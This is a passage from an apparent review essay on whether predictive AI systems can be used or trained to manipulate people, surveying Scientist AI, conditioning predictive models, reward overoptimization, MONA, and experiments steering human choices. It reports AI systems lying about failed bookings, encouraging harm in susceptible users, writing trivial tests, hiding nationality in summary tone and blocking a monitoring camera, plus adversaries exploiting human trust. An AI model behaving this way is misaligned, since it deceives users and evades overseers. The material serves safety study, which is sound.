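Nobody can calculate either factor in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The search would also be hardest at low loss, where it matters most, because a network with random weights almost never has a loss that low.

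For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper has a simpler result that doesn't use it. As training brings the predictor closer to Pₙ, the deployed system approaches the safety of one that uses Pₙ itself. This gives no assurance about real predictors, because their training always stops before they reach Pₙ.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Scientist AI predicts people without manipulating them, but it still learns what it would need to know to manipulate them. Any good predictor of the panel has to learn that reviewers skip appendices, regardless of what its training ignores. Scientist AI must also learn how people respond to its own answers.

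The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor. A writer could ask how likely a review panel is to approve each of a thousand drafts, then submit the one with the highest chance. The guardrail might stop this if the designers had included misleading a review panel in H and the predictor detected what the writer was doing. But each question is harmless by itself, and an innocent applicant might ask the same one.

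The theorem also does not cover small harms, such as one flattering paragraph that wins a grant. It concerns events that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, such as a system's escape from human control. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes, trick queries, several predictors influencing one another, and agents built on top of the predictor.

LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI with Bengio as scientific director, concludes from the theorem that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). This is plausible for the risk that the theorem addresses, a predictor with hidden goals, because such a predictor would have to give inaccurate estimates of harm. But the expected gain for a writer who searches the predictor grows in proportion to the predictor's accuracy. LawZero says that its argument doesn't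 cover deliberate misuse.

### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

Critics of an earlier version of Scientist AI, published in 2025, thought it separated predictors from agents too sharply. A program that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, but if someone plays its top-rated move every turn, the unchanged program is playing chess.

Defenders replied that the difference lies in how a system selects its outputs. If the user started playing the lowest-rated move instead of the highest-rated one, the classifier would keep giving the same ratings and lose. An agent that wanted to win, and knew what the user was doing, would give its best move the lowest rating. A predictor that reports the truth doesn't adapt its answers to what people will do with them, except where the answer itself changes the facts. So using its answers doesn't turn it into something that works against its users.

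This is a good reply to the fear that the predictor has a hidden agenda, but it doesn't address the user's aims. People will often act directly on a predictor's answers, for instance by asking which control program would work best in a robot and then installing it.

Critics also argued that agents may reach a given level of ability with less computing power than non-agentic systems. If competition forces developers to reach that level, a non-agentic system will need more training, and the extra training could make it agentic. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases and run programs under rules that people can inspect, while the predictor stays disinterested. This partly answers Branwen's objection, but the theorem doesn't cover the agents that competition would push developers to build.

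Another criticism was that a predictor that ignored its own influence would be less accurate, because people consult it to act on its answers. The 2026 design largely avoids this problem because the predictor can still estimate the effects of released answers when someone asks, even though its training does not account for them.

If the guardrail is watching an AI system more capable than the predictor, that system may be able to disguise what its actions are for. The theorem doesn't help here, because the predictor's mistake would be unintentional.

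Many of these disputes depend on experiments that Bengio and colleagues propose but don't report. One is to ask the predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or someone's claim about it. Others would check whether its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, or whether features that training can detect also identify dangerous predictors. If those features do identify them, C_bad may be large.

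### Asking for a prediction of good human work

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose a way to use language models as predictors, without any planning. They treat a model as predicting what its data-collection process would record, and compare that process to a set of cameras pointed at the world. A user gives the model part of what the cameras recorded, such as the opening of a research report, and the model predicts the rest. The user can then ask what very good researchers would write, instead of asking the model to choose actions.

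The proposal assumes that the model is myopic and only predicts. Hubinger and colleagues expect this goal to be easier to train into a model than most others, because prediction is a simple objective.

Users can specify only what the predictor would observe, not what is true. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. It was predicting a document that claims success, which need not contain a working solution.

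The main objection comes from Hubinger and colleagues themselves, who argue that a model asked for outstanding work may predict an author who isn't human. In 1990 an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from two great players, but by 2022 it most likely came from a computer. The same could happen with research, and the computer producing it might not be benign.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people publishing a convincing solution to alignment within a year, and 1 in 50,000 to a misaligned AI publishing a convincing fake to mislead its readers. If a user asks for the text of a convincing solution published that year, the model should assign a probability of one in six to that text being a fake. If the user asks for a result that people have only a one in a million chance of producing, and the AI's chance stays the same, the probability of a fake rises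 to 95 per cent.

A model predicting what a deceptive AI would write would produce manipulative text because that was its most accurate prediction. This could happen even if nobody searched the model for persuasive text and its training didn't reward influence. The model also wouldn't have to be as capable as the AI it was predicting, since even a rough guess at what a skilled deceiver would write could mislead people.

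Hubinger and colleagues see a circularity here. Predicting the future is safe if dangerous AI systems are unlikely to exist in it, but in that case the world would probably have been safe anyway. They recommend asking for the work of people in a world without advanced AI. Users could also ask about the present, which contains fewer powerful AI systems than the future might. But a brilliant result is less likely to appear today than in thirty years, so asking for one now makes a strange explanation for it more probable. Even so, they consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from language models.

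Given such a request, Scientist AI would return the probability that a solution is correct instead of writing one in the voice of its likely author. If its data suggested a hidden deceiver, an honest estimate of harm should rise, making the guardrail more likely to withhold the answer.

### Imitating people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend systems that predict what a person would do next and then do it. Their central argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI system that took over the world and allowed human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. An imitator is trained to be indistinguishable from people, and it should get closer to that as it becomes more capable.

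The main objection is that a good imitator may contain a planner. People plan, so a system that imitates them well must be able to plan, and it might use that ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that an internal planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects. If the imitator is predicting how a manager would order computers, the routine may produce a list of emails for the manager to send. The imitator uses this list to predict the manager's next step, and nothing inside the network sends the emails.

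Yudkowsky raises a related objection. Predicting well requires choosing what to think about, so the imitator may develop a part that directs its attention toward making accurate predictions. That part might try to gain control of the world to make its predictions better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have never had a visible effect outside the current computation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that they affect only that computation, so it would have no reason to think it could change the outside world.

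Cohen and Hutter also consider deceptive alignment, in which a planner inside the network imitates people during training so that it survives to pursue its own goal later. The planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A part that approved everything would work as well, so training should gradually remove the planner and use its weights for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. It becomes more complicated when the same weights serve both the planner and the imitator.

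Cohen and Hutter apply this argument only to pure imitation, and they see a serious danger in systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Developers of today's language models usually begin with imitation but then add reinforcement learning, often with human approval as the reward.

Imitation also gives much less protection against manipulation than against extinction, because an imitator copies what people do, and people manipulate each other every day but have never taken over the world. An imitator trained on grant applicants could sometimes flatter the panel chair or move a failed pilot study into an appendix and still be accurate. Developers could train it only on scrupulous applicants, but even they have rare lapses. A writer who generated a thousand drafts and submitted the one predicted most likely to be approved could still end up choosing a draft that reproduced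 one of those lapses.

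## Tests with simulated people

A writer who submits the best of a thousand drafts can't tell from the forecasts how much of the predicted gain is real. Measuring that would require the panel's true verdict on every draft, which no real panel would give. Researchers have therefore replaced the people with programs, which can judge any number of outputs. The researchers also know, or can look up, how these programs work.

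### Where the true score peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict which of two answers the gold model would choose. The researchers then searched for answers that the proxies scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

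One of their search methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as the writer does with drafts. The other, reinforcement learning, adjusts the language model that writes the answers. They measured the amount of search by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence and R is the average gain in gold score, the results fit these curves:

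- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly further search erodes them. Both can vary with the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and its gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd, and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

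The next table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and two invented values of β. The lower β represents a more robust proxy.

| Answers searched | d | True gain, β = 0.25 | True gain, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The true gain peaks at about 150 answers in the first case and 1,400 in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

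One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. When the number of answers was increased to 100, the one with the highest proxy score described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

The gold model stayed the same throughout, so beyond the peak the search was raising the predicted score without raising the gold score. This is direct evidence that a hard search can make the third step of the search argument fail. Before the peak, however, the gold score rises too, so a writer who stops in time wins real approval. Finding the peak would require some true verdicts.

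The experiment treats the gold score as the truth, so it doesn't show whether the approval was deserved. An answer that manipulated the judge would count as a success. Gao and colleagues say that the experiment leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour didn't improve the gold score it reached at a given divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with GPT-4's verdicts used as a substitute for the truth.

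Gao and colleagues found that proxies did better with more data, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In an idealised model where answers have independent, normally distributed true scores, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons the judge has made, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise the limit, and only more evidence about the judge can.

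Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about equally well. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, but they haven't tested the formula with human judges. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. So a funder who keeps recording decisions lets a writer search further before the predictor fails, but each extra gain takes many times more decisions than the last. The proof may be too pessimistic about a predictor that learns general facts about a judge, because in the idealised model a comparison reveals nothing about answers other than those compared.

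### Learners that change their own data

A test with a fixed judge can't show whether a system will learn to change the people it predicts. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave simple learners a way to change their own future data, then checked whether the short-sighted ones would use it.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages zero, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But a myopic learner, which considers only the current round, should defect, and under ordinary training nearly all of them did.

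Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth at regular intervals. Each learner's own training was still myopic, and the outer loop ranked learners only by their reward in the last round. But learners that had cooperated in the previous round started the last one with an advantage, so the outer loop tended to copy cooperators. Large groups of learners often ended up cooperating, especially when the copying was frequent.

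A second test used a predictor that guesses two numbers, both of which average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. With ordinary training the predictor guessed zero, but with the outer loop it often guessed more than 0.5. In the funder's case, selecting predictors for low loss would similarly favour the one that predicts 0.95.

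Short-sightedness sometimes failed even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so most of the rewards it received for cooperating came after earlier cooperation, which had raised them. The learner wrongly counted that increase as part of the value of cooperating now.

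The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that one learner's investment benefits the next one to arrive. This brought cooperation close to the ordinary level in most cases, but cooperation stayed as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and copying after every round.

The remedy didn't work well in a larger simulation of a news site, where a recommender predicted which type of article each visitor would click. Putting an article at the top raised that type of visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors who disliked the top articles came back less often. Recommenders trained with the outer loop, which selected them for accuracy, became accurate sooner, but their audience and its interests also changed faster. They changed their audience more than recommenders trained without the loop if they were more than 60 per cent accurate,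 and less if they were not.

This fits the view that better prediction and more steering go together, but it is weak evidence because the simulation's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change people. The tests are more informative about training, because they show that an outer loop can undo the myopia of each learner's own training.

### Recommenders that move preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the same danger with a more detailed model of users. Each simulated user had a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, and chose items accordingly. Preferences then drifted toward whatever the user expected to find satisfying, a rule the researchers adapted from economics. All the users started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences at 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly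 than those at nearby points, so a recommender could win more engagement by shifting users' preferences there.

A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement shifted simulated users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the preference space. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less.

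To detect such shifts, Carroll and colleagues gave each recommended item three scores, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. A recommender that overwrites people's tastes does well on the first score but badly on the other two. The researchers trained the penalised recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally.

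| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. A business that earns money from engagement would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

These recommenders learned by interacting with the simulated users directly. Carroll and colleagues also trained a human model only on records of what users had been offered and what they chose. It predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. This predictor, built from ordinary records, was enough for a recommender to learn steering from. A long-term recommender trained only inside it scored 6.40 for engagement with the simulated users themselves, more than the myopic recommender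 trained on them directly.

The same human model also helped prevent steering. A penalised recommender trained in it scored 5.61 by users' initial preferences, while the unpenalised one scored −1.24. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender, which had in effect been trained to find ways to raise engagement in that model. The model put the total of its three scores at 7.17, when the actual total was 3.36. Nearly all of that error was in the two scores meant to detect harmful shifts. The model still ranked the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one, so a designer who relied on it would have made the right choice.

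Someone still has to decide which changes in people are acceptable. A person who takes up a new interest after reading a good article has moved away from both their initial and their natural preferences, so the recommender would be penalized. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They also assumed that the human model's designer roughly knows how preferences lead to choices, and they deliberately chose a simulation in which the recommender would benefit from manipulation.

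### Language models trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, another language model rated its answers as a user might, and training made the well-rated kinds of answer more likely. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases.

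In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had gone through, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, gave good ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. Larger models from a different family also became more harmful after such training.

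Most people who talk to a chatbot about a personal problem wouldn't reward encouragement to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with only 2 per cent of users susceptible, and described those users in ways that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other 98 per cent rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible minority and to behave properly with everyone else. The same thing happened when details other than gullibility distinguished the two groups.

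Selective behaviour of this kind is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users were susceptible, an auditor who read 20 conversations chosen at random would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none that involved a susceptible user. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often scored the trained chatbots no worse than the original, and showed no difference between them when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

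Two remedies did less than Williams and colleagues expected. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

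The chatbot in these experiments learned from ratings alone which cues marked a susceptible user and how to respond to them, roughly as Cotra expected of Alex. There was no separate predictor of users. Manipulation also didn't require long-term planning. The conversations had only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns didn't add much harm, perhaps because that training was unstable. Making such a chatbot myopic would therefore reduce manipulation very little, since a single flattering answer can earn its reward immediately.

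Williams and colleagues simulated users because repeatedly deploying the chatbot to collect real ratings would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users, since the chatbot was able to learn to target a group that small. This is a reasonable argument that such targeting could happen, but it depends on those users leaving cues that a chatbot can recognise. Paid raters usually leave fewer cues, because the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

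### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Some tricks take several steps, and the training method MONA is designed to prevent them. Its training is myopic, so an overseer supplies the missing foresight by judging how useful each action looks for what comes later. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

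In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automated judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It received a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. Training with MONA produced better code but a lower reward, because the model was no longer rewarded in the first step for making the second one easy.

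In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always determined the right answer, while the sign of their cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. For instance, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, and got much worse when Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationality label. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the label made no difference.

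The third was a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera to hide the hole, then pushed both blocks in for two points. The MONA agent scored one point, as intended.

MONA reduces performance more when the overseer's judgment is worse. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval signal in the grid world noisier, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to perform well. A longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. More generally, a MONA system won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see in advance. They give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Given this loss of performance, they consider MONA unnecessary for the systems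 of early 2025 and propose it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

The overseer must also judge an action without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from them, the summaries began to convey nationality again. Better prediction could make oversight worse in the same way. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly expect a high score, leading the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why.

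Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA also leaves the system with a reason to manipulate the overseer within a single step. A system trained this way to write proposals could still hide the failed pilot in an appendix.

### Weaknesses that the makers chose

A researcher or a language model gave each simulated person in these experiments their weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues decided where on the circle users would become predictable, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated ratings. Such experiments can show that a training method will find an existing weakness, even if only one user in fifty has it, but not how many real people have that weakness or how far anyone could manipulate them.

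Simulated people also lack defences that real people have. A real traveller who believes a false booking confirmation will eventually discover that there is no ticket and complain, but the simulated traveller gave a rating before that could happen. But real people probably also have weaknesses that no researcher thought to include, and a system cannot find those in a simulation.

A language model that plays the user is a predictor of how people respond, and training a chatbot against it optimizes the chatbot's answers against that predictor. The chatbot may then learn answers that persuade the simulated user but would not persuade a person, just as the tornado scored well on the proxy but not on the gold model. Some of what looks like manipulation of people in these experiments could work only on the simulated user, and finding out how much would require testing the answers on real people.

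## Experiments that used models of human choice to steer real choices

Several teams have tested the search argument on people. They fit a model to records of how people choose, search it for inputs that should produce a particular choice, and then try those inputs on people who weren't in the records. Most of the tasks are small computer games, so the researchers can measure exactly how much the choices change.

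### An adversary trained on simulated players

The best-known of these experiments used a model first developed to study how patients with depression and healthy volunteers make decisions. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained this model, a recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of past events, to predict a person's next choice in a simple task.

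In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same kind of network to steer people's choices. They first fitted the network, which they call the learner model, to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. After each action a person takes, the model updates its internal state from the action, the reward and what is on the screen, then gives a probability for each possible next action.

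They then froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls the learner model's rewards or observations and earns points when the learner model behaves as the designers want. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people. They then connected the adversary to real players. In two of the three tasks, the learner model received each player's actual choices as input, and the adversary used the model's internal state to decide what to do next.

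In the first task, a person picks one of two squares 100 times and sees a smiling face worth one cent whenever the pick wins. Before each pick, the adversary secretly decides whether each square will pay. It tries to make the person favour a target square, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither is better overall. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had chosen both squares equally often.

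The adversary steers people by controlling which rewards they discover. It tends to place both squares' rewards on trials where the person will probably pick the target, so they usually find the target's rewards and miss the other square's. If it could place all 25 of the other square's rewards on trials where the person had a 10 per cent chance of picking that square, they would find only two or three on average. In simulations, once a player had settled on the target, the adversary also saved some of the target's rewards for later and used more of them if the player started picking the other square.

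A player who comes to prefer the target may be reasoning soundly, because the target did bring more reward on the trials they saw. But the adversary has given them a misleading sample. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, so it would probably cover this case.

The adversary drew 76.4 per cent of the learner model's choices to the target, a higher share than it achieved with people. About three-quarters of the predicted shift carried over to real players. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the records. Some of the shortfall could also come from overoptimization, since an adversary can push the learner model into situations that the records don't cover. The researchers kept their networks small to limit this problem, and they suggest refitting the model to people's actual responses and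 repeating the search if an attempt fails.

In the second task, people press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The rare shape appears on 35 of 350 trials. The adversary can change only the order of the shapes and gets no information about the person playing. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The 139 people who then faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order. Both groups included only people who made fewer than 32 errors.

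The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't stay alert for them. The effect was small, at two extra errors in 350 trials. But the steering clearly bypassed reasoning, since nobody has a reason to press the bar by mistake, and it required only a forecast of how people behave on average.

The third task is a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 232 people whose trustee repaid at random, then trained two adversaries with different aims.

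One adversary tried to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

The other adversary tried to end the game with both sides earning the same amount. If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves each side with 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5 units, no repayment can equalize that round's earnings. The fair adversary therefore repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments. Against 155 people, it left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the random trustee or the selfish adversary did.

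Both adversaries were trained on the same learner model, so changing the goal was enough to turn a program that exploited trust into one that shared the money. This is good evidence that a predictor of behaviour in this game contains information that can be used to steer that behaviour. But keeping the predictor secret wouldn't necessarily prevent steering. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that other methods can train an adversary directly on recorded games, without a separate model of the players.

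### What happens when the model is wrong

Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary for a Q-learner, a much simpler kind of player. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan) reports the results of swapping the two adversaries. All the results below are from simulations in the two-square task.

| Adversary trained on | Target choices by model of Q-learners | Target choices by model of people |
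|---|---|---|
| Model of Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

The adversary trained to steer Q-learners shifted the model of people by only 8 points from equal choice, compared with 26 points for the adversary trained to steer people. Q-learners and people both learn from rewards, but they differ in when they switch squares, and the adversary has to predict those switches to hide rewards. So a model can describe how people learn in general and still be a poor guide to steering them.

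Images designed using a model of something other than people can also slightly affect people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes tiny changes to images, designed to make image-recognition networks misclassify them. In one experiment, the changes had a reliable effect on people, who chose the answer favoured by the change on 52 per cent of trials, when chance was 50. A neural network that hadn't been used to create the changes chose that answer on 85.3 per cent of trials.

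### The choice engineering competition

The two-square task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether numerical models of choice could bias people more effectively than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants worked under the same limits on rewards as the adversary. They could submit a static schedule, which fixed all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic one, which responded to each person's choices.

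About 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules satisfy these rules. No one could try them all, even in simulation, but an entrant with a predictor could use a computer to search for good ones. Dan and Loewenstein demonstrated this on simulated Q-learners:

| Schedule | Target choices by Q-learners |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, other option's last | 55% |
| Static, optimised for Q-learning | 64% |
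| Dynamic, optimised for Q-learning | 70% |
| Static, optimised for a different model | 53% |
| Dynamic, optimised for a different model | 52% |

The right model steered choices much better than the rule of thumb, and the wrong one did slightly worse. Dan and Loewenstein therefore proposed judging models of choice by how well they steer people. This would avoid the difficult problem of how much to penalise a complicated model for its extra flexibility, and would test models in a wider range of conditions than usual.

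The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most effective algorithm, RaCaS. Its designers based it on a guess that people are attracted to regular patterns, rather than on a fitted model. RaCaS first rewards every second pick of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before making rewards more frequent again. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target. RaCaS places the other option's rewards on trials where it predicts the person will stay with the pattern, and leaves any remaining ones until the end.

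Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two nearly identical versions of RaCaS. The organisers tested them on 262 people in total, who chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. Both versions beat every other entry, and they led the best static schedule by about five percentage points. The people who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28, so following the pattern reduced people's rewards.

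The best steering in the competition therefore didn't come from the most accurate numerical forecast. RaCaS relies on a rough model of people, the assumption that they will stay with a pattern, but it doesn't require the probability of each choice. This fits the earlier theoretical result that steering can require less knowledge than accurate forecasting. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also argue that models based only on learning from rewards leave out people's attraction to patterns, so searching such a model for ways to steer people wouldn't reveal this one.

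The researchers can't yet say why the pattern worked. People may have liked being able to predict rewards, felt more in control, or wanted to avoid risk. Ordinary learning from rewards probably contributed too, because people found about three-quarters of their rewards on the target side.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary reached 70 per cent, nearly the same score as RaCaS, under the same limits on rewards and also with workers from Mechanical Turk. The experiments were separate, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but RaCaS's win doesn't show that fitted models are poor tools for steering. The adversary worked by searching a model fitted to records, and nobody gave it a theory of what attracts people. A designer with a good predictor may therefore not need much psychological insight. RaCaS's win also doesn't show whether more accurate fitted models bring more influence over real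 people.

### Altering the explanations that come with AI advice

In the reward games, people had no reason to prefer either square at the start. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied decisions about which people might already have opinions. An AI system gave participants a recommendation and an explanation that scored how strongly each feature of the case supported or opposed the recommendation. Participants then made the final decision themselves.

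In four separate tasks, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased, and whether a text was toxic. For each task, Li and Yin first collected 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people. They trained a small neural network on these to predict a person's final decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It predicted these decisions correctly 74 per cent of the time for income, 79 for reoffending, 65 for bias and 76 for toxicity.

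Li and Yin then searched for explanations that would lead people to a target decision. Let x be the case, m the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1) and e′ the new list of scores. The search tries to

minimise −ln P(target | x, m, e′), subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = m.

P is the behaviour model's forecast. The condition is that the scores, taken together, must support the recommendation the AI actually made. The search requires no access to the AI system and leaves the recommendation unchanged, so someone who controlled only the display of explanations could carry it out.

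Li and Yin chose targets that would make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "won't reoffend" for every white one. They tested the altered explanations on 65 to 92 new people per task and compared these people with others who saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP.

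They measured unfairness by comparing how often people made each type of error about each group. In three of the four tasks, the altered explanations significantly widened a gap between groups, in false positives for income and reoffending and in false negatives for political bias. In the fourth task, toxicity, the gap in false positives also widened, but the evidence was weaker (p < 0.1). Steering didn't require a very accurate predictor, since the one for political bias was wrong on about a third of the decisions.

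The altered explanations may simply have been uninformative, so that people fell back on their own stereotypes. A group that saw random scores would have helped to test this. But Li and Yin also used the same behaviour models for a benign purpose, and the results count against that possibility. Here the models were used to steer people towards the decision that a separate program produced by combining the AI's recommendation with an independent human judgment. The resulting explanations made people's decisions significantly more accurate than standard explanations did for income, reoffending and political bias, but made no significant difference for toxicity, where people were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

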